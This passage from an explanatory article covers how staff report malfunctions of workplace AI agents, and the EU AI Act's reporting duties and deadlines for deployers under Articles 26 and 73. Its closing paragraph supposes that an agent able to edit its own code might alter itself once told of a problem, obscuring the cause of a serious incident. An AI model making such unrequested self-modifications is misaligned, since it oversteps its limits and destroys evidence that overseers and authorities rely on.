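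A fixed route mainly helps people choose the right recipient. It might also make them more willing to report, since following a written rule feels less like meddling than deciding to complain about a system that a colleague set up. The Commission's work is a legal analysis and provides no evidence for this effect. When reports go to the agent, the route also has to ensure that the agent reads them before it acts, as the guard against unread messages did.

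Naming an owner has risks too. If every report goes to the shift lead, reports can pile up when the shift lead is busy, and a shift lead who dismisses reports can block them all. The person responsible for assurance should be able to see reports that the owner closed without action. Other staff may also pay less attention once the agent is officially someone else's responsibility, much as some managers checked drafts less carefully when the author was an "AI employee". A manager could test the reporting route by sending a trial report on a night shift and timing the response.

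### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some reports about "high-risk" AI systems compulsory. It distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and others because they are part of regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that only chooses bays for parcels would probably not count as high-risk.

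These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for reporting serious incidents.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets out whom a deployer must tell. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the deadlines in *Article 73* apply to the deployer instead. Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that enforce the rules.

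| Situation | Whom the deployer must tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring produces information relevant to the provider | The provider | No fixed deadline |
| Using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority; the deployer must also suspend use | Without undue delay |
| The deployer identifies a serious incident | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities | Immediately |
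| The deployer identifies a serious incident but can't reach the provider | The market surveillance authority, under the rules that normally bind the provider | As soon as a causal link is established or reasonably likely, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident |

The limit in the last row falls to ten days if someone has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Draft guidance counts a provider as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

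A serious incident means serious harm, such as a death, major damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Most malfunctions, such as a morning of misrouted parcels, are much less severe. If a high-risk system is already in use when the rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

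Another gap could affect warehouse robots. The 2026 regulation moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the provider's duty to report serious incidents but need not reflect Article 26, so a firm using such a robot may have no matching duty to tell the provider about a risk unless the new rules add one.

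Where Article 26 does apply, it specifies who outside the organisation should receive the report. It also supports two earlier steps. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, which comes close to naming an owner, and they must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which helps with locating a fault. But the duty to report falls on the organisation, not the loader, and the organisation can't report a malfunction that its staff never mentioned.

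Legal deadlines could encourage firms to send hurried reports with little information, or so many reports that the authorities can't read them properly. Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows a firm to send an incomplete first report followed by a full one. This is sensible because the firm can raise the alarm before it knows whether the agent or an underlying system failed.

A quick fix could also conflict with the law. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that might obscure the cause. An agent that can edit its own code might make such a change when someone tells it about the problem. A careful owner would stop the agent and save its logs before anyone asked it to correct itself.
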